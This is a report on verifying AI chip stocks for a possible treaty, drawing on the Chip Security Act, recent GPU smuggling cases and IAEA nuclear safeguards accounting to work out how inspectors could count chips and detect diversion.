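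Both versions would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, which amounts to a registry. Rehman wants the registry to be compulsory, partly because its records could help verify a later treaty.

As of 5 December 2026, the Act is not law, but its prospects are good. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last that leaders needed to attach the Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The leaders have not yet released the final text, so the deadlines and the optional registry could still change.

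### Whether the checks are feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, described the response of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment, so the account depends on Foster's memory.

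In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its GPUs will have to use the tool, which already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date. Even if all 100,000 were Rubin GPUs, they would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, which is less than 5% of the total that all chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

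Nvidia is about to require location checks for some of its customers, so it is hard to keep calling them infeasible. It is fairer to call them untested, because the tool's users have mostly been owners who opted in. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location, and a government hiding chips to evade a treaty would be such an adversary.

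Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible at scale and that a location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or a middleman with ties to China. This is a serious problem for export control, which depends on who benefits from the chip. It matters less for an account of military stocks, which must first establish whether the chip is at an inspected site or an excluded military one.

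Nvidia has also said that it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act does not require them and has a clause to that effect. It answers the worry about air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, by saying that their owners could choose periodic on-site audits instead. Audits would work for a bank, but not for a weapons laboratory that refuses to admit auditors.

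### When a chip lawfully enters a closed site

Suppose a state declares that it will move ten Rubin racks, with 720 GPUs, from an open data centre to a military site. Before the operator shuts the racks down, a landmark server sends a challenge to every GPU, and inspectors in the hall check that the racks are there. The registry then has 720 signed responses, a date, and a total of about 6,370 H100-equivalents to mark as excluded.

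Once chips move into an excluded military inventory, every mechanism in the Chip Security Act becomes hard to use. A location check based on signal delay needs a connection that a classified network may not have, and even if it had one, the army would not want foreigners to learn the site's position to within 20 miles. Auditors cannot enter the site, and an attestation would be only the state's own word. The last verified record is therefore of the chips leaving the inspected inventory.

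The departure record also has a weakness, because a chip cannot respond to challenges once its power is off. A crew could swap some of the GPUs between the last response and the gate, so inspectors would have to watch the loading or seal the racks. In a case like Venado, where only the network changed, the last response before the change would have to serve as the departure record. A lack of response would be a poor substitute for that record, because chips also stop responding when they break or lose their connection. The state should therefore have to declare the transfer first, so that inspectors can question any large group of chips that stops responding without a declaration.

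After the chips left, the registry would still list exactly which ones had entered the excluded inventory and when, so inspectors could watch for any that reappeared. If the state returned 100 of the 720 GPUs, each would have to answer a challenge with its own key before inspectors subtracted it from the excluded total. This would prevent the state from sending back old chips with new labels.

An unexpected reappearance could also expose a false declaration. If a GPU declared as excluded answered a challenge from a commercial data centre, either someone had secretly removed it from the excluded inventory or it had never been moved there. A state might fake a transfer if its ceiling depended on the size of its declared stock, but it would have to keep those GPUs off any network where inspectors could challenge them. False reports of destruction carry the same risk, because a chip reported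 as shredded might later answer a challenge.

None of this helps with chips that never come back, because their registry entries look the same whether the chips are running, broken or at a hidden base. If the registry keeps all of them in the excluded total, that total is a maximum that the state cannot lower with an unsupported claim. The maximum covers only chips that were entered in the registry.

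The record that Commerce might build would be almost no help in accounting for American military stocks. Under Huizenga's June amendment, it would cover only chips in foreign countries, so it would omit a rack moved from a commercial data centre in Virginia to a nearby base. It could show that a foreign army had taken over American chips, but not that the American army had. China would be very unlikely to accept such one-sided coverage in a treaty, and it would probably also want someone other than a BIS-certified organisation to run the landmark servers.

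## Smuggled AI servers: serial numbers and stock counts under test

Smuggling has already tested some of these checks. In three recent cases, companies in Southeast Asia bought Nvidia chips that investigators or reporters later suspected had gone to China. These cases are the best available evidence of how a count of AI hardware can go wrong, although much of that evidence consists of allegations that no court has tried.

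### Dummy servers at two inspections

In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Supermicro, a Californian company that builds AI servers. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a contractor. The office alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that they had a company in Southeast Asia, identified only as Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro allegedly shipped the servers through Taiwan, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

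Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, some of which may have stayed in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors give a figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China.

To hide the missing servers, the men allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummies, non-working physical replicas. Supermicro's own auditors visited in August 2025. In December, the Commerce Department conducted a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Before that visit, according to prosecutors, Sun and another broker reused some of the August dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they then put on the dummies and their boxes. Their use of a hair dryer suggests that they wanted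 to keep the stickers intact, which makes more sense if the stickers were originals than if they were copies that anyone could print.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the trial will now begin in March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant, has cut ties with all three men and describes itself as a victim. Sun's plea leaves little doubt that servers went to China illegally, but it does not establish what Liaw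 or Chang did.

An inspector who relies on labels compares the serial numbers on a list with those on the boxes. A dummy server with a genuine sticker passes that check, as well as a box count, a check of the model names and a video tour. Inspecting more boxes does not help, because every dummy with a genuine sticker passes the same checks.

Switching the servers on would have exposed the dummies at once. Opening the cases might have been enough, depending on how much hardware the replicas contained. Timing a known calculation on each server would be a stronger test, because a cheap computer in the right case would also fail it. A signed response to a challenge would prove the server's identity as well, but of the three GPU models in the indictment (the H100, H200 and B200), reportedly only the B200 supports this. For the other two, testing that a server works would show that it was real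 but not which server it was.

Stored servers are hard to test because they have no power or cooling. At about one kilowatt per GPU, a server with eight H100s needs roughly 8 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary wall socket can supply. Inspectors would have to bring their own test benches. If each test took half an hour, ten benches could test 300 servers in 15 hours, which is slow but not prohibitive for servers that cost several hundred thousand dollars each.

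*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* recounts the indictment's claim that suspicious compliance staff at Supermicro put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Chang then allegedly helped manage access during the audits, found a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. By then Company-1 was one of Supermicro's 15 largest customers, according to *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026). Auditors who work for the seller face a conflict of interest when the customer is that important. Treaty inspectors would not have this conflict, but they would need to choose their own auditors and control access to the hall during a visit.

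In an earlier review of paperwork in 2024, a Supermicro director examined 11 export transactions that the company's former auditor had flagged. Gerut reports that the director found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the export rules. Prosecutors date the start of the alleged scheme to around October 2023. Even a perfect review would have revealed little about the company's other sales, because the 11 transactions were not chosen at random.

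### How many servers to test

Testing every server in a large data centre would take weeks, so inspectors would test a random sample. Suppose a hall holds 10,000 servers, of which 100 are dummies. Each server picked at random has a 99% chance of being real. The chance that a sample of *n* servers includes at least one dummy is roughly:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − dummies ÷ total)ⁿ

For 300 servers this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The exact figure is slightly higher because inspectors would not test the same server twice.

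Inspectors have to test many more servers when there are fewer dummies. With 1,000 dummies in the hall, 29 tests would give the same 95% chance of finding at least one, but with only ten dummies it would take about 2,600. If each server holds eight GPUs, those ten dummies conceal 80 missing chips, while 100 dummies conceal 800. The parties to an agreement would therefore have to decide how many missing chips to tolerate before inspectors could work out a sample size. In the Supermicro case, if nearly every server in the warehouse was a dummy, as prosecutors imply, testing two or three would have been enough.

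The formula assumes that the test detects every dummy in the sample. A label check detects none, so the result is zero for any sample size. If a test detected only half the dummies, perhaps because the owner could sometimes relay a challenge to a real server elsewhere, inspectors would need to test about 600 servers instead of 300.

It also assumes that the operator can't interfere once inspectors have drawn the sample. A sample of 300 from this hall contains only three dummies on average, so an operator who received the list a day early could borrow three real servers, move the right stickers onto them and pass. Inspectors would have to draw the sample on the spot, with the doors guarded, and test the servers where they stand. They would also need to visit a company's sites at the same time, or at least check that no chip's key appeared at two of them.

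Finding a dummy would prove cheating but not its extent. If three of the 300 failed, the best estimate would be 100 dummies in the hall, with a 95% range of about 20 to 290. Inspectors would then need to test the whole hall to correct the account.

### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's visits

Megaspeed, founded in Singapore in 2023, rents out Nvidia GPUs in Southeast Asian data centres to customers such as the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The doubt about Megaspeed concerns where the chips are, and nobody has publicly alleged that visitors saw fakes.

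The main figures come from a Bloomberg investigation published in December 2025. A summary on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC and an article by the Thai news outlet Thairath Online give the same totals, but they are not independent confirmation. According to the Malaysian and Indonesian customs records Bloomberg used, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, including about 136,000 GPUs. More than half were Blackwell GPUs, then Nvidia's newest generation, and most of those had arrived over six months earlier. But Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs on visits to Megaspeed's data centres.

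Half of 136,000 is 68,000, so more than 60,000 Blackwell GPUs probably went unseen during the visits. Nuclear inspectors would call such a difference between records and a physical count "material unaccounted for", a term that covers innocent causes as well as theft. In this case, the visits may not have covered every site, customs officials may have recorded some units wrongly, and the newest arrivals may have been awaiting installation. US rules at the time also let Megaspeed rent Chinese customers chips located outside China, which weakens the motive for smuggling but does not remove it.

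Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had found the missing hardware after checking more warehouses, but it did not say how many chips were there. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays a later Bloomberg report that casts doubt on these checks. Nvidia had told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment.

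GPUs stored in warehouses could explain the gap, but storing that many would be expensive. At the average import price of about $34,000 each, 60,000 GPUs cost roughly $2 billion, and they would lose value every month they sat in boxes. It would also be hard to tell real GPUs from dummies without opening the boxes and testing the contents. Nvidia has not said publicly whether its staff did that.

Bloomberg also found that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, its count was 50,000 too low. If the count covered roughly the same period as the customs records, it left out more than a third of the 136,000 GPUs. An auditor who started from Nvidia's figures could have found every chip on the list and reported that nothing was missing. An incomplete list does more damage than a miscount during an inspection, because a repeat visit with the same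 list would again find nothing missing.

The way Nvidia sells its chips makes the error easier to understand. Tom's Hardware explains that most Nvidia data-centre GPUs reach users through distributors and other intermediaries, so Nvidia may not know who has a given server. Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, apart from parts and replacement components that the Commerce Department later allowed. But Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November. Nvidia's reliance on intermediaries may explain why the chips kept arriving. In a chip registry, such a ban would work only if every server maker and reseller had to check the buyer's status before handing over a chip.

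Authorities have been looking into Megaspeed since 2024. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that US investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Commerce officials and Singaporean police made an on-site check the following month. The authorities have not established that anyone broke export-control law. Megaspeed rejects the allegations and says it operates lawfully.

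On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and officials will presume that applications should be denied. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that in the rule, the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. The department opened its investigation more than two years before the listing and has not yet published an account of where the chips are.

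On 12 November, Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The result will depend heavily on which list the lawyers start from. If they start from Megaspeed's own register, they will miss any chip it omits. They would do better to start from the customs records, count the stock at all sites and warehouses as of one date, and test a random sample of the servers electronically. Even an honest census would come a year late for chips that changed hands in the meantime, so it would also need sales and shipping papers for every GPU no longer there.

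At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further than the company had a year earlier. He acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those records might show how Nvidia arrived at a count that was 50,000 short.

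### A rack traced from Shanghai to Malaysia

In the Megaspeed case, investigators know what went in and are trying to find where it is now. Bloomberg reporters had the opposite problem. On 27 November 2026 they reported that a data centre in Shanghai had a system with 72 Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. They had identified the system from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Its maker, Gigabyte of Taiwan, looked up the numbers and said three days later that they matched shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025.

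Gigabyte said that the equipment should not have been in Shanghai and that the company did not know how it got there. Gigabyte did not name the customer and, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. The Shanghai data centre has links to Megaspeed's former chief executive, who left in August 2025, according to Megaspeed. The link is worth investigating, but it does not show that the rack ever belonged to Megaspeed.

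The serial numbers worked as they should. Within days of the report, a manufacturer could match a rack in one country to a sale in another and name, at least privately, the last customer in its records, so investigators now know whom to ask. With a chip registry, they could identify that customer faster, even if the manufacturer were reluctant to look.

They did not stop the rack from leaving Malaysia, however. According to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026), Gigabyte says it shipped the racks there under an export licence and requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) objects that a signed pledge cannot show a vendor where a rack goes after it ships. Gigabyte also believes it made further small shipments to the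 same customer after the one that reached Shanghai. A check on the first rack when it was due to be installed would have given Gigabyte reason to stop those shipments.

Up to a year passed between the sale and the discovery, which depended on a bank loan. Chinese financing records list a Blackwell rack as security for a $14 million loan and a second Blackwell server at the same site. A borrower who pledges a rack has good reason to give the lender its real serial number, even if the rack should not be in the country. Inspection programmes cannot count on such loan records, and smugglers who have followed the news will probably be more careful about what they pledge.

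Repair requests may not reveal a smuggled rack either, because its owner has little reason to contact Nvidia. The company told Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* describes location checks that Nvidia will require of cloud providers outside the United States, which could shorten the delay in detection. A rack that stopped reporting would raise an alarm within days, but someone would still have to go and look for it.

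Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to the same former executive had raised money using up to $270 million in AI equipment, much of it listed at the Shanghai site. Some of this equipment may not be banned hardware. Even if all of it were GB300s at about $45,000 each, the price in Megaspeed's Malaysian import records, it would amount to about 6,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia's staff did not see on their visits to Megaspeed.

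### Estimates of smuggled chips

Published estimates of AI chip smuggling into China vary widely because they measure different things. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to China and Hong Kong between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS thinks this almost certainly understates the problem, because it had only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved over $1 billion in AI chips between April and July 2025.

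Dividing by Megaspeed's average import price of about $34,000 per GPU puts the figures on a common scale.

| Source | What it covers | Value | Approximate GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | 50 documented shipments, 2023–2025 | $13.4 million | 400 |
| U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York | Alleged diversions by one group over a few weeks of 2025 | $510 million | 15,000 |
| Financial Times, cited by Epoch AI | Smuggled AI chips, April–July 2025 | $1 billion | 30,000 |
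| U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York | All of Company-1's purchases, 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion | 74,000 |

The conversion is rough because smuggled chips may sell for more than the import price and models differ. The rows also overlap, so adding them would count some servers twice. The $510 million is part of the $2.5 billion and falls within the months that the Financial Times covered. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that prosecutors have also charged a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, which would hold about 7,300 more GPUs at eight per server.

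Scher and colleagues' estimate of 100,000 to 1 million smuggled H100s is higher than any of these, which is plausible if most smuggling is never prosecuted or reported. Such a wide range would make it very hard to account for China's excluded inventory. Its ends differ by 900,000 H100s, and until inspectors found those chips, a cautious verifier would have to assume that all of them could be at closed sites. If the ceiling were 500,000, China could fail the test even if no smuggled chips were in military buildings.

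An auditor could also have checked the largest row in the table without access to the hardware. At about one kilowatt each, 74,000 GPUs would draw some 74 megawatts, well above the size at which satellites reliably reveal a data centre. If Company-1 was really using the servers, it needed one very large data centre or several smaller ones, so the auditor could have tested the leases with satellite images and a call to the landlord. This check works only for hardware that its owner claims to be running, which is one reason to be suspicious of a customer that keeps so much of it in storage.

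### Where military transfers differ

Commerce officers could enter Company-1's warehouse and Nvidia's staff could visit Megaspeed's halls, so a better-equipped team could have returned the next week if a check went badly. Any restricted chip found in Shanghai without a licence is also evidence of a violation. Inspectors have neither advantage with an excluded military inventory, because they may not enter it and moving chips into it is lawful.

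Dummies would still be useful to a state that wanted to cheat, mostly at sites inspectors can enter. It could send real servers to a base without declaring them and leave labelled replicas in the commercial hall, so the inspected inventory looked complete. Random electronic tests should work better there than in Company-1's warehouse, because the hall has power and cooling and its servers are normally running. An operator could claim that a dummy was a broken server, so inspectors would need to open any server that did not respond.

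A state could also use dummies to lower its recorded military stock. It might truck replicas out of the base, shred them in front of witnesses, and keep the real servers inside. Inspectors should therefore test the servers before they are shredded. But many servers due for scrapping will no longer work, and a broken chip can't sign a challenge. For those, inspectors would need to open the package and examine the silicon, or leave the chip in the excluded total. Leaving it in the total is easier and avoids understating the military stock, though a state with many genuinely broken chips would resent it.

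The smuggling cases also came to light through records made by people outside the schemes. Customs officers in Malaysia and Indonesia logged Megaspeed's imports, a lender recorded the Shanghai rack, and warehouse cameras filmed the men with the hair dryer. A state that moves servers from a domestic data centre to its own army base crosses no border, needs no loan and can decide who sees the camera footage, so the treaty would have to provide for the missing records.

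## How nuclear inspectors count material and stop counting it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has required governments to keep such records for decades. Under a system called safeguards, its inspectors check that countries do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons. Most of its safeguards agreements follow *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a model text better known as INFCIRC/153. Under this text, the state keeps the records and inspectors check them against their own measurements.

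Inspectors start counting uranium when it is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched (enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction). They do not count uranium ore. Starting a chip account at the packaging plant instead of at the wafer would follow the same logic.

A state must declare its opening stock of nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Inspectors may then go to any location where the declaration, or a visit to check it, indicates that there is material. They would make no such visits to check the opening figure for a closed military chip stock.

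### An account for each area

The basic unit of nuclear accounting is the material balance area, which might be a reactor, a store or one part of a plant. It must be possible to determine how much material each transfer carries in or out of the area and, when necessary, how much is inside. IAEA guidance for governments compares these areas to bank accounts, with an opening balance, deposits, withdrawals and a closing balance.

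A state may ask for a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. This is the closest the model text comes to allowing a closed area within a civilian plant, but the second condition still applies, so the contents must remain measurable. Inspectors could not measure the contents of an excluded military site, so they could not treat it as a material balance area.

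Inside each area, inspectors choose key measurement points, which are places where the material is in a measurable form, typically entrances, exits and storerooms. Whenever material crosses the area's boundary, the state files an inventory change report that identifies the batch, the date, and the areas it left and entered. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month, so the agency may not learn of a movement on 1 March until 30 April. That would be slow for chips, which can run as soon as someone plugs them in.

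From time to time the operator takes stock of everything in the area, and inspectors verify the result. They compare this physical inventory with the book inventory, which is the previous count adjusted for every change since. The difference is the unaccounted-for material:

unaccounted-for material = beginning stock + additions − removals − ending stock

The ending stock then becomes the next period's beginning stock, so inspectors never have to go back further than the last verified count.

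Seals and cameras reduce inspectors' work. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors can rely on the previous measurement of its contents. Some power reactors run for 18 months between refuellings. When an annual check falls within that period, inspectors verify the fuel outside the core and rely on a seal for the fuel inside. The model text calls accounting the fundamental measure and seals and cameras complementary ones. The state must report without delay any unexpected change in containment that could have allowed someone to remove material.

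The text also limits how much routine inspection a state has to accept. The limit is 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor or sealed store, and at least 450 for a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. The limit for these plants is higher partly because such material is closer to weapons use and partly because it is much harder to measure.

### Why the books rarely balance

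At most reactors and fuel stores, the material stays in fuel assemblies that inspectors can identify and count. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, unaccounted-for material in such places should be zero. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls any other result at a site with only countable items a serious problem, because it means that an item is lost, diverted or misplaced, or that the bookkeeping is inadequate.

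In plants that process gas, liquid or powder, the operator has to weigh, sample and analyse the material, and each step adds a small error. Some material also stays behind in pipes and filters, where it is difficult to measure. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that the balance is therefore never exactly zero, even when nothing is wrong. MUF stands for material unaccounted for, and sigma for its standard deviation, a measure of the likely error. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain.

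The error depends on the kind of plant. The glossary gives expected standard deviations of 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separate waste stores. For a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kg. The agency puts the amount that might be enough for one bomb at 8 kg. Stealing 8 kg would change the annual balance by only a tenth of its standard deviation, so inspectors could not detect the theft from the balance alone.

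Inspectors can improve their chances of detecting theft by calculating the material balance more often and tracking how it changes over time. Random errors should produce gains in some periods and losses in others, but the losses from a steady theft accumulate.

When material moves between areas, the sender and the receiver each have a figure for it. If the sender records 100 kg of uranium oxide in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the shipper/receiver difference is 5 kg. The state reports this difference separately from unaccounted-for material, so a loss on the road or a badly calibrated scale is not mistaken for a loss inside the plant. The agency also matches shipments with receipts and asks the state about any left unmatched.

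Someone who wants to steal material can keep the records accurate and hope that measurement error hides the loss. They can also falsify the records so that no gap appears, by overstating shipments and waste or understating receipts and production. Inspectors then have to find the loss by measuring the material themselves. The glossary singles out waste and other losses that nobody has verified, because an operator can use them to adjust the gap to any figure.

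### How material leaves the accounts

Safeguards end on a quantity of material when the agency determines that a reactor has consumed it, that dilution has made it useless for any relevant nuclear activity, or that it has become "practicably irrecoverable". The state can only request this decision.

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025) explains that "practicably irrecoverable" is an economic test. Producing similar material from scratch must be cheaper than recovering the material in the waste. The state must provide evidence of the waste's final form (such as concrete or glass), how concentrated the nuclear material is and how evenly it is spread. Inspectors may verify this evidence.

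Some duties continue afterwards. If the operator has bound waste into a solid such as concrete or glass, the state generally has to tell the agency where it is and report any later move. Before trying to recover the material, the state must also warn the agency and put the material back under safeguards.

For untreated waste, the agency limits the total amount as well as the concentration. A case study in the guide, based on real experience, shows why both limits are useful. A former enrichment plant had left an estimated 4,000 kg of low-enriched uranium in more than 40,000 tonnes of soil. Soil below a set level of radioactivity could go to landfill, so the operator proposed blending dirtier soil with cleaner soil until all of it qualified. The national authority refused on environmental grounds. Even without blending, the soil below the limit held up to 2,800 kg of uranium, about one and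 a half times what the agency treats as significant for a weapon, and the agreed plan capped the total.

Exported material remains the exporting state's responsibility, and on its account, until the receiving state takes responsibility for it, which must happen no later than its arrival. The exporter normally notifies the IAEA at least two weeks before packing the material, and inspectors may measure and seal it. If the material will not be under IAEA safeguards at its destination, the exporter has three months to get the agency confirmation of the transfer from the receiving state.

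The notice rule applies to shipments above one "effective kilogram", a unit that weights material by its usefulness. Smaller shipments to the same country within three months count together, so an exporter cannot avoid giving notice by splitting a large order.

A state may also want uranium for a non-nuclear purpose, such as making alloys or ceramics. It must agree on terms with the agency, and safeguards end only if both accept that nobody could practicably recover the uranium. If recovery is possible, the state can ask for an exemption instead.

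A state can also exempt small quantities of material, whatever their use. The agency must grant these exemptions on request, but the total exempt material in the country may never exceed fixed limits. For plutonium the limit is 1 kg, an eighth of the amount that might be enough for a bomb. Enriched uranium counts toward the same limit, but each kilogram counts for less the lower its enrichment. A state could therefore exempt about 1.1 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or 80 kg enriched to 5%, but not both. If the operator later stores or processes exempt material together with safeguarded material, safeguards apply to it again.

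The model text also allows inspections to lapse while a state uses material for a permitted military purpose, such as submarine propulsion.

### Substitution in the older system

*The Agency's Safeguards System* (IAEA, 1968), known as INFCIRC/66, is the basis for older agreements that cover only specified items, such as a reactor and fuel supplied from abroad. A country with such an agreement may own other uranium that nobody inspects. If the IAEA agrees, the country can have safeguards lifted from one batch by placing an equivalent, previously uninspected batch under them.

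The substitute must be the same element and must not already be under safeguards. It has to contain at least as much fissionable material by weight, at a similar or higher concentration. A state therefore could not withdraw 100 kg of uranium enriched to 4% and offer about 570 kg of natural uranium in its place, although each contains 4 kg of uranium-235. (In one exception, the agency may accept plutonium in place of uranium enriched to 5% or less.)

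A state can also take plutonium in spent fuel out of safeguards for up to six months while the fuel is reprocessed, if it puts highly enriched uranium under safeguards in its place. That uranium must contain as much uranium-235 by weight as there is plutonium.

Under INFCIRC/153, substitution is impossible because all civilian material is already under safeguards, so the state has nothing left to offer. Under an agreement that inspected every civilian chip, the state would likewise have no civilian chips to offer, but it could offer chips from its excluded military inventory. If the army wanted 100 new Rubin GPUs from a commercial hall, it could send out 100 of its own Rubin GPUs in exchange. By analogy with the concentration rule, it could not send 880 old H100s instead, even though they have the same total computing power.

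A treaty that allowed transfers only by substitution would freeze the declared part of the excluded inventory at its starting size, without inspectors needing to know that size. The rule would also have to cover new chips from factories. It would suit governments that want a freeze but refuse to reveal their military stocks. An army that expected to expand its computing power would almost certainly reject it.

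### The account of one data hall

Suppose inspectors treat a data hall as a material balance area. It begins the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, sends 1,500 to a military site and has 100 destroyed in front of witnesses. The book inventory is 10,400, but a count finds only 10,380:

10,000 + 2,000 − 1,500 − 100 − 10,380 = 20 chips unaccounted for

To see what this means in computing power, assume the hall began with H100s, all the new chips were Rubin GPUs at 8.8 H100-equivalents each, the army took only Rubins, and the 100 destroyed chips were H100s.

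| Entry | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Received | +2,000 | +17,600 |
| Sent to the military site | −1,500 | −13,200 |
| Destroyed before witnesses | −100 | −100 |
| Book inventory | 10,400 | 14,300 |
| Physical inventory | 10,380 | 14,124 to 14,280 |
| Unaccounted for | 20 | 20 to 176 |

The 20 missing chips are 0.19% of the book inventory. At an enrichment plant, a gap of that size would be within normal measurement error and probably attract little attention. In a data hall, measurement error cannot explain the gap, and inspectors can compare the serial numbers they find with those on the books to identify which 20 chips to ask about.

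Some of the 20 missing chips may be at a repair shop. The supplier may have delivered 1,980 chips instead of 2,000, in which case its records should show the difference. Or the operator may have sent 1,520 chips to the base and declared 1,500. Until someone accounts for the 20 chips, a cautious verifier would add them to the upper estimate of the excluded inventory.

Inspectors need to compare chip identities even when the totals agree. If someone replaced 20 Rubin GPUs with 20 H100s, the count would still match, but the hall would have lost 156 H100-equivalents of computing power.

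Because a thief cannot rely on measurement error, a state that wants to cheat has to falsify either the records or the chips. Which it chooses depends on what it hopes to gain. If a ceiling applies to the excluded inventory, the state will want to move chips there without adding them to the declared total. If it sends 1,520 chips and declares 1,500, the hall will be 20 chips short of its records. But the records will match the hall if 2,020 chips arrive and the operator records 2,000 and sends the extra 20 to the base. They will also match if the operator reports 100 chips destroyed, destroys 80 and sends the other 20 to the base. These are the understated receipts and overstated waste that the glossary warns about. Inspectors need the supplier's delivery records to catch understated receipts, and they need to see every chip destroyed to catch overstated waste.

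The state has less reason to overstate a transfer. If it declares 1,500 chips and sends only 1,480, it can send the other 20 to a secret site and the hall's books will still balance. But those 20 still count toward the ceiling, and the declared total is still a valid maximum for the military and secret sites combined. In the nuclear system, the receiver's measurement would expose this lie. At a closed military site, inspectors would have only the sender's figure, so they would have to verify it themselves before the chips left.

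One nuclear rule would be a poor model for chips. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors who receive notice of an export may not delay the shipment. If they miss it, inspectors in the receiving country can usually measure the material when it arrives. Inspectors who missed a shipment of chips to a military base might never get another chance, so they should count the chips before the shipment leaves. The rule that adds up split shipments would be worth keeping if small transfers needed no advance notice.

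### Wear, repair and resale

Nuclear material leaves the accounts as reactors consume it, but chips are not used up. After five years of work, a chip still counts as one chip, and it can do the same calculations as before until it breaks. If a state neither returned chips nor had them destroyed before witnesses, its recorded total of excluded chips would therefore rise with every transfer.
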